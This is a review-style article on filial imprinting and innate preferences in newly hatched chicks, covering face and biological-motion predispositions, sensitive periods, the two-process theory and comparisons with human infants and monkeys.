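# Filial imprinting and critical periods: how innate guidance and learning work together

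## Innate, learned and critical periods: the background

In filial imprinting, a young animal learns the features of an object it is exposed to soon after hatching or birth, and then follows and prefers that object. In nature the object is usually the mother. Most of the research is on domestic chicks and ducklings, which can move about soon after they hatch. Song learning in other birds is similar. A young zebra finch copies the song of an adult, usually its father, but starts with a bias towards the song of its own species. In both cases the animal has some guidance before it has learned anything, and it learns most readily at a certain age.

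In a typical imprinting experiment, a chick hatches in a dark incubator and spends its first day there. An experimenter then puts it in a running wheel in front of a rotating red box, lit from inside, which is the first object the chick has ever seen. The chick soon tries to approach the box, and after an hour or two the experimenter returns the chick to the dark. The next day the chick has a choice between the red box and a rotating blue cylinder, and it approaches the red box. Bolhuis (1991) set out the general procedure in *Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting*, and its main elements are still in use. In *Novel object recognition in the dorsomedial and ventral hippocampus* (2026), chicks from eggs kept in complete darkness lived alone with a red cylinder.

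Asking whether the chick's attachment to the box is innate combines three questions. The first is what the chick does without relevant experience. It approached the box although nothing had taught it to, and it received neither food nor warmth for doing so. The second is what experience changes. A chick that spends the same hours with the blue cylinder will prefer the cylinder, so the preference for red boxes in particular comes from exposure. The third is how the effect of experience depends on age. An hour with a red box affects a one-day-old chick far more than a two-week-old one.

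Innate preference and learning can both influence a single bird's behaviour. In a 1976 experiment that Bolhuis describes, Patrick Bateson and Jaeckel exposed chicks to either a red or a yellow flashing light and left a third group untrained. Both trained groups preferred the familiar light, but the preference was stronger in the red-trained chicks, and the untrained chicks had a small preference for red. An observer who saw only a red-trained chick choosing red could not have told how much of the choice was due to learning.

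### What the terms mean

"Innate" here describes behaviour that appears without experience of the kind it concerns. Such behaviour may be absent at hatching, since an innate preference can take two days to appear, and it may still be alterable. Showing how far genes are responsible takes a different sort of evidence. Kovach and collaborators supplied some of this evidence by breeding quail over several generations for the colours preferred by naive chicks (those with no experience of the kind under test).

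A predisposition is a preference or bias that appears without experience of the thing preferred. It can be for something simple, such as the colour red, or for a more complex arrangement of features. A behaviour is learned to the extent that a particular experience has changed it. The usual evidence for learning is a difference between animals that were treated the same except for that experience, which is why experimenters train some chicks on the box and others on the cylinder.

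A sensitive period is a stretch of life in which a given experience has an unusually strong and lasting effect. Bateson and Robert Hinde took the older term, "critical period", to imply a sharply bounded phase, outside which the same experience has no lasting effect. Few cases in birds are known to be that strict, so "sensitive period" is the safer term.

### From Spalding to Lorenz

People had noticed for centuries that young birds could attach themselves to the wrong species. Douglas Spalding, a British naturalist, ran the first notable experiments to find out whether chicks must learn to judge distance and direction. He reported in *Instinct, with Original Observations on Young Animals* (1873) that he opened eggs as the chicks began to break out and drew small hoods over their heads before their eyes had opened. He left the hoods on for one to three days. Most of the twenty chicks he then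 unhooded sat stunned for some minutes, but within a quarter of an hour they were pecking at specks and insects with great accuracy.

Spalding also found that chicks would follow any moving object as soon as they could walk, and that by sight alone they were no more inclined to follow a hen than a duck or a person. But chicks that had never seen a hen set off towards the call of one hidden in a box. He discovered the importance of timing by accident, when three chicks that he had kept hooded until nearly four days old fled from him in terror as he uncovered them. He was sure that a day earlier they would have run to him. Although it involved only three chicks, this observation anticipated most of what later researchers had to explain. Spalding's theory that instincts are habits that earlier generations acquired and passed on has not lasted. Sluckin's book *Imprinting and Early Learning* recounts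 that Spalding's article was neglected until the biologist J. B. S. Haldane had it reprinted in 1954.

In Germany, Oskar Heinroth hand-reared birds of many species and found that some, including owls and ravens, would not breed because they courted their keepers. Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian zoologist, built on this work in a 209-page paper published in 1935. Its German title included the word *Kumpan*, or companion, a concept he took from the physiologist Jakob von Uexküll. According to *A new foundation for the study of bird behaviour* (Birkhead and Schulze-Hagen, 2023), later work soon superseded most of the paper's concepts, but its observations have lasted much better.

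Two years later, in his English summary, *The Companion in the Bird's World*, Lorenz proposed "imprinting" as the translation of *Prägung*, a word for the stamping of coins. He thought the process differed from ordinary associative learning in four ways. It took place in a definite period, which for a young partridge's following of its parents lasted only a few hours. Once complete, it was totally irreversible. It could fix the object of a reaction long before the bird first performed it, as when a Muscovy drake hatched by geese grew up to court geese. It attached the bird to a species rather than to an individual.

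Some of the evidence for irreversibility came from a greylag gosling that Lorenz kept away from other geese for more than a week, so that it followed people. He then gave it to a turkey hen. The gosling stayed near the hen for warmth for two weeks, but left her whenever Lorenz walked by. The observation is striking, but it involved only one bird, which had spent its first week with people and had met only one alternative, the turkey hen.

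Lorenz thought that young birds hatch with some innate guidance about what to treat as a parent. Curlew chicks hatched in an incubator, with no other living creature in view, still fled from their keeper. Mallard ducklings would accept him as a parent if he quacked, and gave their lost-duckling call when he stopped. Greylag goslings would greet and follow almost anything that moved or made a sound. Lorenz compared the innate part of this recognition to the stars on an old astronomical map, and imprinting to the figure the artist drew around them. The artist had more freedom when there were fewer stars. In this comparison, the innate and learned parts fit together closely but do not blend. Brigandt (2004), in *The Instinct Concept of the Early Konrad Lorenz*, finds that Lorenz in these years strictly separated instinctive from learned components of behaviour, with no transition between them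 in either evolution or individual development. Earlier writers on instinct had all allowed some transition.

Later research weakened three ideas that people associate with Lorenz's account.

Imprinting takes time, and the idea that it happens in an instant, which the word itself suggests, was the first to be abandoned. Jaynes (1956), in *Imprinting*, observed 18 newly hatched chicks and found that following appeared suddenly, within a few minutes of exposure, and then improved over four days. Laboratory chicks usually need an hour or two with an object to imprint on it, and they keep learning its details after that.

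The strong claim that imprinting is irreversible also proved wrong. Chicks that live with one coloured ball and then with another can come to prefer the second, although their preference for the first may later return. Salzen and Meyer had published such reversals by 1967, but the statement for Lorenz's 1973 Nobel Prize, which Birkhead and Schulze-Hagen quote, still referred to irreversible behaviour patterns.

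The best-known support for a sharp critical period came from the American psychologist Eckhard Hess. He built a circular runway with a moving model duck and, according to the Monitor on Psychology (2011), placed the prime time for imprinting at 13 to 16 hours after hatching. Other experimenters have since induced ten-day-old chicks to follow a new object. The critical period is real, but its length varies with the conditions. Imprinting itself helps to end it, because a chick attached to one object avoids others.

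### Raising a naive animal

To find out what an animal does without some experience, an experimenter has to withhold it. Chicks suit this purpose because they are precocial: they hatch with working senses and can walk almost at once. Versace and Vallortigara (2015), in *Origins of Knowledge*, point to the ethical and practical obstacles to studying unlearned knowledge in other species. Vallortigara notes in *Born Knowing* that a human baby has nearly always seen a face before anyone can test its interest in faces. A chick can go straight from a dark incubator to the test.

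Rearing an animal in darkness deprives it of all visual experience, while rearing it in isolation removes only its contact with other animals. To study the role of hearing, Spalding sealed chicks' ears with gummed paper before they left the shell. Three stayed deaf until he uncovered their ears on the third day, and they then ran straight to a hidden hen. Song researchers compare deafened young songbirds with hearing ones reared out of earshot of adults. Because the hearing birds can still hear themselves, the comparison separates the tutor's contribution from that of the bird's own voice.

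None of this produces an animal without experience. A chick can hear before it hatches, and Spalding had taken his eggs from under a hen, so his three chicks may have heard more before the test than he believed; he thought the hen's call was very nearly their first sound. The American psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb later found that ducklings' preference for the calls of their own species depends on what they hear in the egg within a certain time before hatching. Light also gets through the shell. *Prenatal light exposure affects number sense and the mental number line* (2025) compared 100 chicks from eggs incubated in either light or darkness, and attributed differences in their handling of number to the light. Some laboratories now darken the incubator as well as the hatching chamber, but this does not remove sound or the effects of the chick's own movements.

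Stimulation unrelated to the thing under test can also affect chicks' preferences. Day-old chicks that had spent two one-hour sessions in a running wheel in the dark preferred a stuffed jungle fowl to a red box when tested a day later. Chicks left undisturbed in the incubator showed no such preference. The chicks cannot have learned what a fowl looks like by running in the dark, so the preference is a predisposition in the sense given above, but it needed some experience to bring it out. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, attributes the effect to the mild stress of handling. An experimenter who compared trained chicks only with chicks left in the incubator could therefore mistake an effect of handling for an effect of training.

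Chicks also learn from plain surroundings. Bateson found that they learn the look of their pen and later approach objects that resemble it. This makes sensitive periods hard to measure, because an older chick that ignores a new object may have passed the age for imprinting or may already have imprinted on the walls of its pen.

Deprivation can also do harm. *Sensitive Periods, Vasotocin-Family Peptides, and the Evolution and Development of Social Behavior* (Baran, 2017) gives early vision as an example of experience that normal growth depends on, since animals that see nothing in early life may develop disordered visual tissue in the brain. The absence of a preference is therefore harder to interpret than its presence. If a chick reared in darkness shows a preference, it did not need earlier visual experience to develop it, but if the chick shows none, the cause may be a lack of learning,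 a lack of general stimulation, or damage.

### The preference score

The standard measure of visual imprinting is the preference score, the percentage of a chick's approach in a choice test that goes to the familiar object:

preference score = 100 × (approach to the familiar object ÷ total approach)

If a chick trained on the red box turns its wheel 36 times towards the box and 12 times towards the blue cylinder, its score is 100 × 36 ÷ 48, or 75. A chick trained on the cylinder that ran the same way would score 25. A score of 100 means the chick approached only the familiar object, and 50 means it had no preference. A chick that approaches neither object also scores 50.

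A score of 50 is a fair baseline only if naive chicks like the two objects equally. If they may not, experimenters can test each chick before training and then train it on the object it liked less. In one such experiment reviewed by McCabe, the mean score for the training object was 39.8 before training and 73.0 afterwards. This rise of 33.2 points probably slightly overstates the effect of training, because some chicks will have approached one object less in the first test by chance, and their scores would have moved back towards 50 even without training. The 23 points above 50 are a more cautious estimate, and still a large effect.

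Because the score is a ratio, it doesn't measure how vigorously a chick runs. It also may not show differences in how firmly chicks have learned. In another experiment, chicks trained for 15 minutes and chicks trained for an hour had similar scores the next day. Some chicks from each group then spent time with the unfamiliar object, and those trained for an hour kept more of their preference for the original. Some researchers also count distress calls, which become less frequent when the familiar object is in view.

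### The parts of the brain

The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals it includes the cortex, and in birds it includes the regions that store imprinting and song memories. One of these is the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM), which older papers call the IMHV. Chicks that lose the IMM on both sides before training do not imprint on a visual object. The rest of the forebrain, which includes the hypothalamus, lies below the pallium, as does the brainstem. The optic tectum, part of the midbrain, processes vision and turns the animal towards things. Its counterpart in mammals is the superior colliculus. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor almost 300 million years ago, but their forebrains develop from the same embryonic foundations, so it is reasonable to compare them without expecting every detail to match.

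Learning an imprinting object requires the pallium, but Di Giorgio, Loveland and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Filial responses as predisposed and learned preferences* that structures below it may be enough for the predispositions. This possibility matters for theories that divide the brain into a part that learns during life and a part whose circuits the genome specifies. Such theories have to explain how inherited circuits can direct learning towards something no genome could describe, such as one particular hen. In chicks and songbirds, experimenters can control what the animal encounters and then look for the inherited and learned contributions in different tissue.

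## Preferences for faces before any experience of faces

Research on memory first drew attention to the chick's preference for hens. Gabriel Horn's laboratory found that damage to the IMM eliminated preferences that chicks had acquired for coloured boxes and cylinders, but only reduced their preference for a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the presumed wild ancestor of the domestic hen. Further experiments, described in McCabe's *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (2019), led researchers to conclude that some features of the fowl attract chicks that have never seen one.

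There is similar evidence from chicks with undamaged brains. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* (Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues, 2011) summarises a 1985 experiment in which Mark Johnson and others trained chicks on either the stuffed fowl or a red box. A day later both groups preferred the fowl, although the chicks trained on the box had never seen it before.

### The head of the hen

In 1988 Johnson and Horn tested which features of a stuffed fowl mattered by giving dark-reared chicks a choice between an intact fowl and an altered one. One altered fowl had all the main parts of the body, still whole but in unnatural positions. For another, the "texture fowl", they cut the skin into small pieces and stuck these on a box in random order, which kept the colours and feathers but destroyed the shape of the body. A third was a fowl's head mounted on a box.

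The chicks preferred the intact fowl to the texture fowl, but showed no preference between the intact fowl and either the rearranged one or the head on its box. All the objects that attracted them as much as the intact fowl had a recognisable head, so Johnson and Horn concluded that the chicks were responding to features of the head and neck. A stuffed gadwall duck also attracted the chicks as much as the fowl did, and so did a polecat, which preys on chickens.

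Much of this argument depends on tests in which chicks showed no preference. The two objects may have been equally attractive, or the test may have been too small or too noisy to detect a preference. Nobody had given chicks a choice between a duck or polecat with a visible head and one without until three decades later, when Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara (2019) did so in *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks*. Their chicks stayed in darkness until the test, about 48 hours after hatching, and then spent half an hour in a running wheel between two rotating specimens. In the duck test, black card covered the wings of one specimen and the head of the other, hiding about the same area on each.

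| Choice | Chicks | Average share of running towards the first | Chicks that ran further towards the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact hen or texture hen | 12 | 63% | 10 (and one tie) |
| Intact chick or texture chick | 10 | 60% | 8 |
| Duck with wings covered or duck with head covered | 11 | 66% | 10 |
| Polecat with trunk covered or polecat with head covered | 14 | 50% | 7 |

The duck test is the most direct evidence that the head matters, and it shows that the head need not be a hen's. The polecat's head had no effect. Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara suggest that a reaction to predators may have cancelled the head's attraction, but they regard the question as open. Their result does not strictly contradict Johnson and Horn's earlier one, because Johnson and Horn compared the polecat with a fowl and never covered the polecat's head. Chicks may approach a polecat for some reason other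 than its head.

The groups were small and the preferences were modest. Even in the duck test, the chicks did a third of their running towards the bird with the covered head. Training on an artificial object often produces a stronger preference. The predisposition makes a chick more likely to approach a hen, but does not commit it to one.

### Schematic faces

A stuffed bird differs from a box in too many ways to show exactly what a chick responds to, so later experimenters used drawings. The usual schematic face is a head-shaped outline containing three dark blobs, two side by side for the eyes and one below them for the beak or mouth. The control pattern has the same elements, but the arrangement of the blobs is upside down.

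Rosa Salva, Regolin and Vallortigara (2010), in *Faces are special for newly hatched chicks*, found that two-day-old chicks with no experience of facial features preferred a schematic face to another pattern. A general preference for top-heavy patterns, meaning those with more elements in the upper half, does not seem to explain this result. The chicks still preferred the face when both patterns were equally top-heavy and when the other pattern was more top-heavy. In a separate experiment, chicks showed no preference for top-heavy patterns. The eye region was crucial to the preference for faces.

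In 2011, Rosa Salva and colleagues tested chicks with a photograph of a human face. They kept 40 chicks alone in lit cages lined with white paper, and covered the chicks' eyes or heads whenever they handled them. On the second day, they placed each chick in the middle of a 45 cm runway, with the face at one end and a scrambled image at the other. The scrambled image had the same colours and the same mixture of coarse and fine detail (spatial frequencies) as the face. Twenty-nine chicks went to the face first. On average, the face accounted for 71% of the time that chicks spent near either picture.

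The chicks' preference for human faces is good evidence that the predisposition is broad. But they saw only one pair of pictures, and the scrambled image didn't look like any object, so this experiment alone could not show whether they were interested in faces or in organised shapes generally. The upside-down drawings are a better test of that difference.

Face-like patterns can also frighten animals. Two blobs side by side, without a third, provoke a defensive reaction in several vertebrates, and chickens treat a direct stare as a threat. Lorenzi and Vallortigara, in *Evolutionary and Neural Bases of the Sense of Animacy*, offer two explanations. The third blob may turn a frightening pattern into an attractive one. Age may also explain the difference, since the studies of fear typically used chicks at least a week old, which had already imprinted, while the face studies used new hatchlings.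 Sex also matters in some tests. When the drawn eyes had concentric rings, females approached relatively strongly and males tended to keep away.

### How experience releases the preference

Handling, light or the recorded call of a hen can bring out the preference for the stuffed fowl, just as time in a running wheel in the dark does. Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara played their chicks four 45-minute sessions of rhythmic fragments of music in the dark. The preference takes time to develop after such treatment. In one series of experiments that Rosa Salva and colleagues summarise, it emerged two to five hours later.

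The treatment works only around 24 hours after hatching, so the predisposition has a sensitive period of its own, in addition to the one for imprinting. In an experiment that Bolhuis and Horn report in *Predispositions and learning*, chicks trained on a red box gradually shifted their preference towards the fowl. They did not seem to be forgetting the box, because their preference for it over a new striped blue box did not change with time. Preferences did not shift in chicks trained after the predisposition's sensitive period had ended. Anaesthetic can delay this period, so its timing does not depend only on the chick's age.

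The preference is innate in the sense that it appears without relevant experience, even though something has to release it. Music played in the dark cannot teach a chick that eyes sit above a beak. It probably changes the chick's general state, such as its level of arousal, which allows the preference to appear. But the preference is not innate in the stronger sense of developing whatever happens to the animal. This difference would seldom be noticeable outside the laboratory, because a chick that hatches under a hen hears her calls and bumps into its siblings. McCabe suggests that the mild stress of being alone could also release the preference, at the time when a chick most needs company.

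There is also some evidence that genes contribute. Strains of chick differ in how strongly they prefer the fowl, and Lorenzi and Vallortigara cite direct evidence of inherited variation. Some doubt that development without visual experience could build a detector for a specific number and arrangement of elements. Kobylkov and Vallortigara, in *Face detection mechanisms* (2024), reply that zebrafish larvae have a dedicated neural pathway for responding to small moving prey, though they concede that recognising a face is harder.

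### Face-selective neurons in naive chicks

Behavioural tests show that naive chicks distinguish faces from other patterns, but not how their brains do it. For *Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks* (2024), Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues recorded from single neurons in the caudolateral nidopallium of six chicks that had never seen a face. This region of the pallium combines information from several senses and receives much of its visual input through the optic tectum. A University of Trento press release calls it the avian equivalent of the mammalian prefrontal cortex.

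The chicks lived alone in cages with non-reflective walls, and anyone who fed or handled them wore a full-face mask painted black. Between the third and sixth days, they learned to watch a screen on which an empty head outline appeared, sometimes followed by a mealworm. The experimenters implanted electrodes on the seventh day and recorded between the eighth and twelfth. During the recordings, the screen showed the outline for half a second at a time with blobs inside it. The blobs formed an upright face, an inverted face, three blobs in a line, the two eyes together, each eye alone or the beak alone.

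To count as selective for one pattern, a neuron had to respond to it differently from all six others for at least a tenth of a second. Of 540 neurons, 43 (8%) met this test for the upright face. The proportion was between 6% and 10% in every chick. When the experimenters shuffled the labels on the trials, about 20 neurons passed for any given pattern by chance.

They measured the strength of the effect with a face-selectivity index:

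face-selectivity index = (response to the face − average response to the other patterns) ÷ (response to the face + average response to the other patterns)

A neuron that fires 20 times a second for the face and 10 times for the others scores 10 ÷ 30, or about 0.33. Thirty-two of the 43 neurons had a score at least that far from zero. Four of the 43 had negative scores, because the face reduced their firing. The neurons also responded less strongly when the eyes were shifted to one side, which kept all three blobs but broke the symmetry of the face.

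The experimenters then trained a computer classifier to identify which of eleven pictures a chick was looking at from the activity of its neurons. Using the face-selective neurons, the classifier identified the upright face 42% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. This score was partly inflated because the experimenters had chosen those neurons for their response to that picture. In a fairer test using all the recorded neurons, the classifier still reached 24%. Without the face-selective neurons, it could not distinguish the upright face from the inverted one.

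The number of neurons selective for other stimuli weakens the case for a special face system. Thirty-nine were selective for the beak alone, and 33 each for the inverted face and the linear pattern, only ten fewer than for the upright face. The two counts of 33 were also slightly above chance. Kobylkov and colleagues point out that only the face-selective neurons passed the statistical test by a clearer margin than neurons that appeared selective by chance. The recordings are convincing evidence that this region can distinguish an upright face without having learned about faces, but less convincing evidence that it treats faces quite differently from other arrangements of blobs.

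It is also unclear what the neurons do. About a third of them began their longest selective response only after the picture had disappeared, which is too late for the first detection of a face. They may be more involved in attention or decisions, and nobody has shown that they make a chick approach a face. Researchers have usually assumed that the face detector lies below the pallium, in the optic tectum or nearby. Kobylkov and colleagues think this likely but did not record there.

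### The two-process theory

According to the two-process theory, one mechanism directs a young animal's attention to the right kind of object, and a separate one learns to recognise the individual. In the chick, a predisposition draws the bird towards anything with a suitable head, and imprinting then records that particular animal's appearance. The predisposition only has to affect what the chick looks at and follows; it doesn't have to supply imprinting with a description of a hen. It can therefore be very crude, because nearly everything with a face near a newly hatched chick is a hen or another chick, and the chick learns what distinguishes one hen from another by looking at the hen herself.

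Experiments have separated imprinting from the predisposition. Damage to the IMM prevents imprinting on artificial objects but leaves much of the attraction to the fowl. The neurotoxin DSP4 impairs imprinting at a dose that, according to McCabe, does not affect the predisposition. In older work tabulated by Rosa Salva and colleagues, however, the drug delayed the predisposition's sensitive period, so the separation may not be complete.

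Evidence also suggests that the predisposition affects what chicks become attached to. In a 1988 experiment by Bolhuis and Trooster, chicks that had imprinted on a red box shifted their preference to a stuffed fowl after spending time with it, but chicks that met the fowl first did not shift to the box. A preference for whichever object came first, or whichever came last, would not explain this result, because it would have applied equally to the box and the fowl. An earlier experiment found that chicks imprinted on a live hen would not imprint afterwards on artificial moving objects.

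Learning can pick up much finer detail than the predisposition can. *Face recognition in newly hatched chicks at the onset of vision* (2015) describes chicks that spent their first week in chambers where the only object was a virtual human face. In the second week they could tell it from most unfamiliar faces, and they noticed changes in its age, gender and orientation.

Newly hatched tortoises also respond to schematic faces, even though they get no parental care, so face preferences may not have originally evolved for attachment to a parent. Lorenzi and Vallortigara suggest that recognising a face may help tortoise hatchlings disperse.

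Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, extended the theory to human babies. They proposed that babies are born with information about the structure of faces, which guides newborns' preference for face-like patterns. They called this information Conspec, from "conspecific", a member of the same species. A second device, Conlern, learns what people look like, but in their account it does not influence where a baby looks until two months of age. A newborn cannot walk towards its mother, so Conspec has to work by directing its gaze, which gives the developing cortex plenty of faces to learn from.

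In the original version of the theory, Conlern took over from Conspec in infancy. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* (2015) describes a later version, in which Conspec is a detector below the cortex that responds to coarse detail and stays active throughout life.

### Newborn and unborn babies

The first evidence from babies came before Morton and Johnson's theory, in 1975, when Goren and colleagues reported that babies only minutes old would follow a schematic face more than a scrambled one. Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues replicated the basic result in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline* (1991). In a second hospital, they found that both the arrangement of the features and some aspects of the features themselves mattered in the first hour of life. The preference for following faces declined during the second month, about when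 Morton and Johnson expected Conlern to start influencing behaviour.

Rosa Salva and colleagues also tested 13 newborns, aged one to five days, with the kind of pictures they had shown to chicks. The babies spent 78% of their looking time on the face. The similarity to the chicks' 71% means little by itself, because one figure measures looking and the other measures where a chick stood. A more useful difference is that the chicks, unlike the babies, had no chance to learn about faces before the test.

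Vallortigara argues that babies do not learn the preference in their first minutes or hours. In electrical recordings of newborns' brains, the response to a schematic face made of three blobs weakened over the hours after birth. If experience were creating the preference, the response should have grown. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because a baby that had learned what real faces look like might well respond less to a schematic one. Vallortigara also cites a sixteen-year-old boy who had a profound inability to recognise faces after contracting meningitis on the first day of life. His case suggests that other brain tissue could not later take over the damaged tissue's work, but it does not show that the damaged tissue was already working at birth.

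In 2017 Vincent Reid and colleagues tested for a face preference before birth by shining patterns of light through the mother's abdomen. They reported that fetuses in the last third of pregnancy reacted more to three dots arranged as an upright face than to the same dots inverted. Critics disputed the methods and the analysis. The mother's tissues scatter light, so it is uncertain what pattern reached the fetus. Until someone repeats the result with a better check on that pattern, the evidence from chicks for a preference without experience is much stronger.

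### A general bias for top-heavy patterns

Some researchers argue that newborns look at faces because they prefer any pattern with more elements in its upper half, not because they have any information about faces. A face fits this description because it has two eyes above one mouth. *Face Processing in Early Development* (2022) gives one proposed cause of the preference, which is that the part of the retina that sees the upper visual field has more receptors and is more sensitive. In 2004 Macchi Cassia and colleagues found that newborns preferred patterns with more high-contrast elements at the top whether or not the patterns were faces.

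At three months, babies no longer show a consistent preference for top-heavy patterns. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* (2018) describes the change as a progression towards a preference for faces alone, which probably results from extensive experience with them. This change does not distinguish between the theories, because both a general bias followed by learning and Conspec followed by Conlern would produce it.

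The chick experiments are strong evidence against the top-heavy account of chicks' preferences. Chicks preferred the schematic face to patterns that were equally top-heavy, and the face-selective neurons responded less to the linear pattern, which was also top-heavy. Babies may differ from chicks, and for them Kobylkov and Vallortigara rely on electrical recordings by Buiatti and colleagues, who found no general top-heavy bias in newborns aged one to four days. They also point out that other properties matter. For example, newborns stop preferring a face when its light and dark areas are reversed, even though the reversed face is just as top-heavy.

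They conclude that a purely sensory account would need several filters, for contrast, symmetry, the outline of the head and so on, and that the preference therefore can't be a by-product of any one of them. This is fair, though a defender of the sensory account could answer that each filter might have evolved for some other purpose. The dispute matters a good deal for what the genome specifies, but less for the two-process theory, because a top-heavy bias would also turn a newborn towards the faces around it and give the learning mechanism much the same input.

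### Evidence from monkeys

Researchers can record from neurons much more freely in monkeys than in babies, and monkeys have face areas in the cortex like those of humans. If Conspec lies below the cortex, the superior colliculus is an obvious place to look. Neurons there in adult monkeys respond more strongly to face-like patterns than to scrambled ones, and Kobylkov and Vallortigara take the speed of the response as a sign that feedback from the cortex has not shaped it. However, the neurons responded equally to upright and inverted faces, which chicks and newborn babies can tell apart. The recordings make a face detector in the colliculus plausible, but they could not show that one is present at birth, because the monkeys had years of experience of faces.

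The most serious evidence against an innate face system comes from monkeys raised without seeing faces. Arcaro, Livingstone and colleagues reported in 2017 that these monkeys did not develop the usual face areas in the cortex. The monkeys also showed no interest in faces, which was more surprising because normally raised monkeys looked at faces even before their face areas had formed.

In defense of an innate mechanism, Kobylkov and colleagues note that brain imaging could miss face-selective neurons that are few and scattered, and that other researchers had found such neurons in infant monkeys, firing at lower rates than in adults. Defenders also argue that months of deprivation can damage a system present at birth, so seeing faces may maintain the system rather than create it. The presence of scattered neurons would not explain why the deprived monkeys lacked interest in faces. Damage could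 explain it, but only if the innate mechanism is fragile, and this explanation would be hard to refute with any experiment that takes months.

Another deprivation experiment had the opposite result. According to *Face processing in animal models* (2024), Japanese macaques raised for several months without seeing faces still preferred both monkey and human faces to other things. After they saw faces of only one of these species, their preference narrowed to that species. This closely matches what the two-process theory predicts. But the monkeys could feel their own faces with their hands, as Rosa Salva and colleagues point out, and the control objects differed from faces in many ways. The two experiments also used different species of macaque, so the conflict remains unresolved.

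Arcaro and Livingstone have proposed that face areas in the cortex develop without an innate category of faces. A newborn monkey's visual cortex already contains a map of the visual field, and different parts of the map respond best to different simple properties, such as curvature. Monkeys tend to look straight at faces, so the part that handles the centre of gaze receives most of them, and in this account experience gradually turns it into a face area. Kobylkov and Vallortigara ask why the centre of the map would have properties so well suited to faces unless evolution had adapted it to important sights like them. The findings from naive chicks count more directly against the proposal, because the chicks' neurons distinguished an upright face from an inverted one with virtually the same brightness and spatial frequencies. But the chick's caudolateral nidopallium has no direct counterpart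 among the face areas of the primate cortex, and the proposal could be right about how those areas form even if something below the cortex makes a newborn look at faces. Kobylkov and colleagues say that testing for such a mechanism would require recording from those deeper structures in young animals that have never seen a face.

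## Preferences for the movement of living things

The stuffed hens in these experiments had realistic heads but only rotated. A real hen walks, and its walk could also help a naive chick find it. Researchers had long known that chicks follow moving objects more readily than still ones, but Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) pointed out in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* that nobody had checked whether all kinds of movement attract chicks equally well.

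### Hens made of dots

To study movement separately from appearance, an experimenter has to remove the hen's colour, feathers and outline. In 1973 the psychologist Gunnar Johansson showed that a few points of light on a walker's joints are enough for people to see someone walking. Such an animation is called a point-light display, and the pattern of movement it conveys is called biological motion.

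Vallortigara and colleagues made their display from a video of a hen, placing 13 dots on its main joints in each frame and removing everything else. Twenty-three frames covered a full stride, which played in a loop. They also removed the hen's forward movement across the screen, so it seemed to walk on a treadmill.

A chick might have liked the dots because they still formed the rough shape of a hen, or simply because they moved. Three control displays, with the same number of dots and the same average speed, controlled for these possibilities.

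| Display | How it was made | What it kept | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | One frame of the walking hen turned about a vertical axis | The hen-like arrangement | Movement of the body's parts relative to one another |
| Random | Each dot wandered in arbitrary directions within the same area | The number of dots and their average speeds | The arrangement, the coordination and the repeating stride |
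| Scrambled | Each dot shifted 1 cm up, down, left or right, then moved as before | Each dot's own path and speed | The correct arrangement of the joints |

They also made a walking cat in the same way as the hen.

The 765 chicks hatched in total darkness. Two hours later, still in the dark, each spent half an hour on a slow treadmill, because work with stuffed fowl had suggested that innate preferences need such activity to develop. Each chick then spent six minutes in an 80 cm runway with a different display at each end. Each was tested once, with 95 or 100 chicks for each pair of displays.

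The chicks spent more time near the walking hen, the scrambled hen and the walking cat than near either control, the rigid or the random display. They showed no preference between the walking hen and the scrambled hen, or between the walking hen and the cat. Because the groups were large, this lack of preference is fairly informative. The chicks' preference for the walking hen was also significantly stronger against the rigid and random displays than against the scrambled hen.

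The preference therefore extends beyond hens, even to an animal that might eat the chick. As with faces, a crude preference may be enough, since imprinting can supply the details. The preference was probably not strong, however. Miura and Matsushima call it weak in *Visual exposure to point-light animation induces a predisposed preference to biological motion*, and large groups can reveal even a modest effect.

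It is less clear what the chicks were responding to. Vallortigara and colleagues suggest semi-rigid movement, in which some points, such as two on the same part of a leg, stay a fixed distance apart while their distance from other points changes. This does not fit the scrambled hen very well, because if two dots on a swinging leg are shifted in different directions, the distance between them no longer stays fixed. The chicks may have responded to the paths of individual dots, which scrambling preserved. Gravity also seems to matter. In 2006 Vallortigara and Regolin found that naive chicks tended to line up with the direction a dotted hen was walking, but not when the display was upside down, even though turning it over does not change the distances between the dots.

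Human babies show a similar preference. Simion and colleagues reported in 2008 that two-day-old babies looked longer at biological motion than at other moving dots. Unlike the chicks, however, these babies had already seen people move for two days.

### How watching movement brings out the preference

Miura and Matsushima (2012), in *Preference for biological motion in domestic chicks*, tested whether the preference would appear without special treatment such as the treadmill. Their chicks stayed in the dark until they watched one display for two separate hours. It showed a walking hen, a rigid rotating hen, dots swinging together like a pendulum, dots moving at random, or dots that stayed still. Another group saw no display. The chicks then had two five-minute tests in which they could choose between the walking hen and the rotating hen.

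Males preferred the walking hen after watching any moving display, including the random dots, but had no clear preference after watching still dots or nothing. Females preferred the walking hen only if they had already watched it.

The score was the time spent near the walking hen minus the time near the rotating one, so it could not exceed 600 seconds. In the best-fitting statistical model, the groups with a preference averaged about 298 seconds and the others about 22. This large difference is probably exaggerated, because each group had only seven to ten chicks of each sex and Miura and Matsushima chose the model from 25 ways of dividing the groups.

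Ordinary learning does not easily explain the males' behaviour. Males that had watched random dots chose the walking hen although they had never seen anything walk, and males that had watched the rotating hen chose the walking one over the display they knew. A liking for novelty could explain the second choice, but then males that had watched the walking hen should have chosen the rotating one, and they did not. The preference still depended on experience. It seems that the males had to see something move before the preference appeared, but did not have to learn what to prefer. Exercise alone was not enough, because chicks that watched still dots approached the screen about as often as many of the others but did not develop the preference.

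The females' results are harder to interpret. Imprinting could explain why they chose the walking hen after watching it. In a second experiment, females that had watched random dots preferred the walking hen to the walking cat, while males did not. Miura and Matsushima suggest that females are choosier. But females given the same training had shown no clear preference for the walking hen over a rotating one, which should have been an easier choice.

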